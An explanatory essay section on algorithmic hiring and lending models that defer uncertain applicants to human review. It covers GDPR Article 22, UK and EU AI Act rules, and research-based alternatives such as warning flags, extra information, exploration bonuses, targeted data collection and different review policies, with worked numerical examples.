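Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

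In the hiring example, Article 22 therefore raises doubts about the decisions on the 870 applicants whom the model judges alone, not the 130 who go to the recruiter. Most of the 870 belong to group A. Under Article 22, the threshold gives group B more protection, since its members are four times as likely to get a human decision.

The UK has loosened its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations may generally make significant decisions by automated means alone if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based even partly on special categories of data, which include ethnicity, health and religion but not sex or age. A threshold that ignores group membership is therefore easier to use under this law than one that takes ethnicity as an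 input.

These data protection safeguards apply only if a decision involves no "meaningful human involvement", which the government can define further. This gives employers an incentive to add a human reviewer. Sargeant and colleagues point out that doing so can increase the risk of indirect discrimination, because the reviewer may be biased or may overrule favorable predictions more often for some groups. The employer is responsible under equality law for what the reviewer does.

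The EU's AI Act regulates oversight of the system more than individual decisions. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on the output, and disregard or override it. Employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Article 10 addresses poor representation more directly by requiring training data to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for hiring software and other stand-alone high-risk systems.

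The AI Act does not require a person to decide every case, so an employer could satisfy Article 14 with or without abstention. But abstention can weaken oversight of the remaining cases. If the system sends every doubtful file to a recruiter, whoever supervises the other decisions may assume they are safe and approve them without looking. In the hiring example, 15 of the 60 automatic decisions about group B are wrong, and the system flagged none of them as doubtful. Sargeant and colleagues warn that confident predictions approved this way may in substance be solely automated decisions. They recommend recording the model's uncertainty, whether it triggered a review, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed with any prediction shown.

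An employer could satisfy both kinds of law by having a recruiter properly consider all 1,000 applications, which would also put everyone through the same process. But that would take nearly eight times as many reviews, which the employer bought the model to avoid. The UK's right to human intervention requires fewer reviews because applicants have to ask for it. Most of those who ask will have been rejected, so a review can usually only help them. Carla wouldn't get that choice, because the threshold sends her to the recruiter before anyone has decided anything about her.

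## What can be done instead of abstaining?

Abstaining is only one way to respond when a model is unsure about an applicant like Carla, whom the threshold sends to a recruiter. The employer could show the recruiter the prediction with a warning, find out more about Carla, or interview her partly to learn how people like her turn out. It could also improve the model or change who gets a review.

### Show the prediction with a warning

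Sargeant and colleagues call this selective friction. The system always shows its prediction and adds a yellow flag when its uncertainty is above the threshold. The recruiter therefore still sees information that abstention would hide.

There are four possible results when a lender sees an uncertain prediction about a borrower:

| Uncertain prediction | Lender grants the loan | Lender refuses the loan |
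|---|---|---|
| Will repay | Lender agrees with the model | Lender overrides a favorable prediction |
| Will default | Lender overrides an unfavorable prediction | Lender agrees with the model |

Sargeant and colleagues are most worried about a lender who overrides a favorable prediction, because the applicant would have got the loan if the lender had followed the model. The lender may know something the model doesn't, but may also be prejudiced or distrust anything flagged. If lenders override favorable predictions more often for a group that already gets more flags, the flags harm the people they were meant to protect.

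Overriding an unfavorable prediction is more likely to help someone from a poorly represented group, since a lender may be able to supply information missing from the data. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this happens systematically, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They cite Angelova and colleagues' study as evidence about lenders, although it was about bail judges.

Careless overrides do more harm than good, even if they are split evenly between acceptances and rejections. Suppose, as before, that the model would accept 20 of group B's 40 uncertain applicants and reject the other 20, and would be wrong about five people in each set. If the recruiter overrides four acceptances and four rejections at random, about three suitable people are rejected who would have been accepted, and only about one is accepted who would have been rejected.

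Sargeant and colleagues prefer warnings to abstention on legal grounds, but leave open whether warnings improve decisions. They think this depends on the reviewers' training and on how often warnings appear, since people stop noticing a warning they see constantly. They cite *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS risk scores at sentencing if each report came with five written warnings. They doubt that the warnings made judges more skeptical, because judges can't easily evaluate the tool and the score still influences them after they see it.

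A flag also helps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. For group B, flagged and unflagged predictions are both right 75% of the time, so the flag would make the recruiter doubt 30 correct predictions and would not warn them about the 15 errors the model makes confidently. But flagging predictions still lets the employer count how often recruiters override favorable ones in each group, which it can't do if recruiters never see the predictions.

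### Find out more about the person

*The Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) argues that lenders and employers should collect more information about disadvantaged applicants instead of lowering the standard for them. Reich calls this "Affirmative Information".

The argument starts from the way uncertainty pulls predictions toward an average. If a model's features account for the difference in average ability between two groups, each person's prediction moves toward the average of their own group, even if the model never sees who belongs to which. In Reich's model, someone from group g with true ability a can expect a prediction of

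(1 − γ) × group average + γ × a,

where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the data explain. Suppose one group averages 60 points and another 50, and γ is 0.5 for both. Two people with a true ability of 80 can expect predictions of 70 and 65, so a cut-off of 68 would probably exclude the one from the lower-average group. Deleting group labels doesn't help, because features such as income have the same effect. But if better data raise γ to 0.8 for the lower-average group, its member can expect a prediction of 74. A weak member of the same group, with a true ability of 40, would see the expected prediction fall from 45 to 42.

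Reich proves that there are only two ways to stop qualified people in the lower-average group from facing more rejections than qualified people in the other. The decision-maker must accept more of the group than its share of qualified people, or predict its outcomes more accurately. The reason is that, for any group,

share of qualified people accepted = precision × (acceptance rate ÷ share who are qualified),

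where precision is the share of accepted people who are qualified. Suppose 40% of the group is qualified, the lender accepts 40% of it, and precision is 75%. Then 75% of its qualified members get a loan. To raise this to 90%, the lender could increase precision to 90%. Or it could accept 48% of the group, and even that would be enough only if precision didn't fall.

Reich tested the idea on a US government survey by predicting who would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills in every month of 2014. A simple model used assets, debt and income. At every cut-off, it was less likely to approve reliable payers with at most a high school education than those with more education. Reich then simulated a lender with two remedies. Using a separate cut-off for each group equalized approval rates for reliable payers, but partly by lowering the rate for the more educated group. Giving the model much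 more information about the less educated group, such as detailed household finances, food security and use of social programs, raised that group's rate and left the other's almost unchanged. With this information, the lender also made more good loans, with about as many defaults.

These profits don't include the cost of the extra data, and Reich notes that the method may help less where the cut-off is lenient. The less educated group also made up 45% of the sample, so the model had plenty of cases for learning how the new information related to the outcome. With only 100 past cases from group B, an employer that added dozens of variables could easily make its predictions worse. It would do better to collect something that needs little interpretation, such as a work sample. Asking only one racial group for more information would raise the same legal problem as any other group-based rule,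 so the employer should ask everyone, or everyone whose predictions are uncertain.

An employer can get more information about an applicant without a full review. *Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) studies hiring in stages, where later stages such as in-person visits reveal more than résumés but cost more. In simulations with data from a large US computer science graduate program, its algorithms for deciding whom to assess further made better choices or spent less than the existing process. In the hiring example, reviewing all 130 uncertain applicants costs $130,000. If a $100 work sample settled half of these cases, the employer would spend $13,000 on samples and $65,000 on reviews, a total of $78,000.

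### Choose uncertain candidates in order to learn

An employer can also treat uncertainty as a reason to pick someone. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) argues that ordinary hiring models favor groups with a proven record because they consider only the current vacancy. An employer that hires repeatedly also gains from what it learns about less familiar candidates.

Their algorithm gives each applicant a score equal to

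predicted chance of success + α × B(x).

B(x) is the exploration bonus for an applicant with features x:

B(x) = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)].

Here x̄ is the average applicant, and V records how much each feature varies, summed over all the training cases. The bonus is therefore large for someone who differs from the average in a way that is rare in the training data, and it shrinks as cases accumulate. Li and colleagues set α to 1.96, so the score is the top of a 95% confidence interval, an estimate of how good the applicant might plausibly be.

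Suppose the model has only one feature, whether someone has a foreign degree, and 100 of its 1,000 past cases have one. Multiplied by α, the bonus is about 0.19 for an applicant with a foreign degree and 0.02 for one without. If their predicted chances of success are 0.60 and 0.70, their scores are 0.79 and 0.72, and the applicant with the foreign degree gets the interview. If the employer adds 300 more cases with foreign degrees and the predictions stay the same, the bonuses become about 0.08 and 0.04. The scores are then 0.68 and 0.74, so the applicant without a foreign degree gets the interview.

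Li and colleagues tested this on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés. The researchers trained an ordinary model and an exploring one on interviewed applicants from 2016 and 2017 to predict who would get and accept an offer. They then had both models choose from the applicants of 2018 and early 2019, updating the models after every 100 applicants.

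| | Recruiters | Ordinary model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those chosen who would take a job at the company | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models chose much better than the recruiters by the company's own standard, but only the exploring model chose more Black and Hispanic applicants. In a version that could not see race, ethnicity or gender, these applicants still made up 14% of those chosen. An ordinary model with a quota matching the applicant pool did much worse on quality, and only about 10% of those it chose were likely to take a job. Li and colleagues think this is because the quota forced it to pick a fixed number of minority applicants at a time, however strong they were.

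The company never used these models, and nobody knows how the applicants it didn't interview would have done. Li and colleagues estimated their results from similar applicants whom it did interview. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted strengths or weaknesses missing from the data. There is little sign that they did, because the company assigned résumés to recruiters at random and the strict recruiters' choices were no better than the lenient ones'. A more basic limitation is that success here means an offer from the company's own managers, who may be biased. Only 296 workers in the training data had performance ratings.

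Exploration and abstention both respond to uncertainty about an applicant by having a person look at her more closely, but they affect her very differently. Abstention may delay her while others take the jobs. Exploration moves her ahead of people with better predictions because her prediction is uncertain, and gives her an interview she would otherwise have missed. In exchange, the employer interviews some weaker candidates, and the applicants she displaces miss out on interviews.

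However, a bonus doesn't guarantee a poorly represented group anything. It rewards unusual features of any kind, and in this study Black and Hispanic applicants' bonuses were only slightly larger on average. When the researchers simulated a fall in the quality of minority applicants, the exploring model chose far fewer of them once it had learned of the fall. The method also suits interviews better than decisions in which a mistake is dangerous. For example, a hospital should not act on an optimistic guess that a dark-skinned patient's mole is harmless.

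### When do deferred cases teach the model anything?

Abstention would be easier to defend as a temporary measure if each deferred case reduced the uncertainty in the next one. That happens only if someone observes the true outcome and adds it to the training data.

The employer sees how applicants perform only if it hires them. Suppose again that 40% of automatic decisions are job offers and that the recruiter hires 10% of the applicants she reviews, because most of the jobs are already filled. The employer then learns how 24 of the 60 group B applicants with confident predictions perform, but only four of the 40 with uncertain ones. Next year's model will therefore have more data on the kinds of people whose predictions were already confident but very little new data on people like Carla, so it will probably abstain on them again.

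A medical referral can provide much more information. If a dermatologist takes a biopsy of a suspicious mole, the laboratory result shows whether the model would have been right. A hospital that withholds a skin model from dark-skinned patients could still photograph their moles, run the model without showing anyone the result, and compare its predictions with the diagnoses. If it doesn't take the photographs, these patients will remain as scarce in the data as before.

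Employers can also draw false conclusions from deferred cases. Li and colleagues describe two common shortcuts in hiring software. Some developers train a model to predict recruiters' decisions instead of applicants' success, and others count everyone who didn't get an interview as a failure. With either shortcut, an employer whose recruiter had no jobs left for deferred applicants would train its model to rate people like Carla as unsuitable.

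A subtler problem arises when recruiters choose people for reasons that the data don't record. Li and colleagues imagine a model that would select 50 theater majors for interviews when recruiters have interviewed only five. If recruiters picked those five for unrecorded strengths, the model will overestimate theater majors in general. Similarly, if a recruiter hires people with employment gaps only when they explain them well, the model may learn to ignore gaps. Recording the reasons for each decision would reduce this problem.

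Exploration produces outcomes faster because the model selects the people it needs to learn about. In another simulation, Li and colleagues gradually raised the quality of Black applicants until every one of them would have succeeded. The exploring model learned this quickly and selected many more of them. The ordinary model learned it much more slowly because it rarely selected Black applicants. In the real data, neither model visibly learned anything over 16 months, so an employer shouldn't expect quick results.

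### Improve the model

Collecting more cases from group B is the obvious remedy, and the first ones are worth the most. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, extend Chen and colleagues' error curve so that other groups' data can help too:

error for the group ≈ σ²n_g^(−p) + τ²n^(−q) + δ,

where n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the total. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate for each dataset. If τ is close to zero, only the group's own cases help.

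Suppose an employer has 900 past cases from group A and 100 from group B, and that in the first term, σ is the same for both groups and p is 0.5. Adding one case from group B then reduces group B's error 27 times as much as adding one from group A reduces group A's. Group B has a ninth as many applicants, so the effect on total errors is three times as large. Under these assumptions, an employer that cared only about overall accuracy would draw about 19% of its training data from group B, almost twice the group's share of applicants.

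The gain per case varies widely in real data. In photographs of skin lesions, Rolf and colleagues estimated p at 0.20 for patients aged 55 and over. Doubling the number of images of these patients would cut the model's error for them by about 13%, and halving the error would take 32 times as many images. For pictures of animals in another dataset, p was 0.47, so a little over four times as many would halve the error. Rolf and colleagues warn that such estimates are imprecise. When they used small pilot samples of book reviews to plan larger collections, the plans worked well on average, but the recommended share for one genre in the largest collection ranged from almost nothing to 82%. They also found that giving more weight to a scarce group's existing cases can help, but less than having enough cases.

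Sometimes more data from a group makes no difference. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, took models that had already learned from a general sample and trained them further on datasets in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. Leaving older patients out of this extra training did not make a chest X-ray model less accurate for them, but leaving out images from one source made a skin model almost 10% less accurate on images from that source. Neither a group's scarcity nor a model's poor performance on it reliably predicted whether more data would help. The best predictor was how differently the model internally represented the group and the rest of the data, which a developer can check before paying for new data.

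Borrowing data from elsewhere is riskier. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive care patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, the additions improved accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but almost always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Choosing the source with the most patients from a group did not reliably help that group. Combining new data with recalibration worked best. In *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), adding data from three other hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 58% to 83% at one hospital but lowered it from 75% to 50% at another, probably because the samples were small.

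Collecting data also burdens the group. For example, an employer that asked deaf applicants for extra recordings would be asking them to help fix its software. Rolf and colleagues caution that targeted collection can amount to surveillance or bypass people's consent.

The developer can also change how the model uses the cases it has. A separate model for group B would learn what an employment gap means for its members, but from only 100 cases. A fully pooled model would use all 1,000 cases but treat an employment gap the same way in both groups. Rolf and colleagues analyze a compromise in which the groups share the weight on each feature but have different baselines. If there are ten features and their weights are the same in both groups, the squared error for group B would be about 2% above the unavoidable minimum, compared with about 12% for a separate model.

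Partial pooling gives group B its own weight for a gap but pulls that weight toward the shared one, more strongly when the group has fewer cases. This suits small groups, since the model departs from the general pattern only as far as the evidence justifies. But it can't do much for a group with five cases, and it won't help where records contain too little information, as Blattner and Nelson found when separate models failed to improve credit scores. It also uses group membership at the time of the decision, which brings legal risks.

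### Change who gets a review

The employer could keep human review but stop using the model's uncertainty to decide who gets it. The table is based on three assumptions: the recruiter is wrong about 20% of each group, the model accepts 40% of each group, and the model's rejections are as reliable as its acceptances. In the last row, one in five rejected applicants asks for a review, regardless of how strong their case is.

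| Who gets a review | Reviews | Wrong decisions, group A | Wrong decisions, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 90 | 25 |
| Uncertain cases | 130 | 63 | 23 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 180 | 20 |
| A random 13% | 130 | 102 | 24 |
| Rejected applicants who ask | 120 | 101 | 24 |

Reviewing everyone gives group B the fewest wrong decisions. But it costs $1 million instead of $130,000, and it doubles errors in group A compared with no review, because the recruiter is less accurate than the model for that group.

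Reviewing a random sample treats the groups alike, but it wastes most of the reviews on cases the model would have got right. It is more useful as a check on the model's confident decisions, which the uncertainty threshold never sends for review. A random 13% of applicants would include about eight of the 60 confident decisions about group B and two of the 15 errors among them. That is too few to reveal the problem in one round, so the employer would have to sample group B more heavily or combine several rounds. A recruiter's disagreement with the model also doesn't prove the model is wrong.

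Letting rejected applicants ask for a review leads to about as many errors as random review, but the errors it adds come from accepting unsuitable people. The results would be better than those in the table if people with strong cases were more likely to ask.

The drawback is that the people who most need a review may not know they need one. Beth's rejection is much more likely to be wrong than Anna's, but both get the same message and neither can see how reliable the model is for her. If members of group B expect employers to turn them down, they may ask for a review less often. The employer could offer a review in every rejection letter, but if all 600 rejected applicants accepted, it would have to do more than four times as many reviews as under the threshold.
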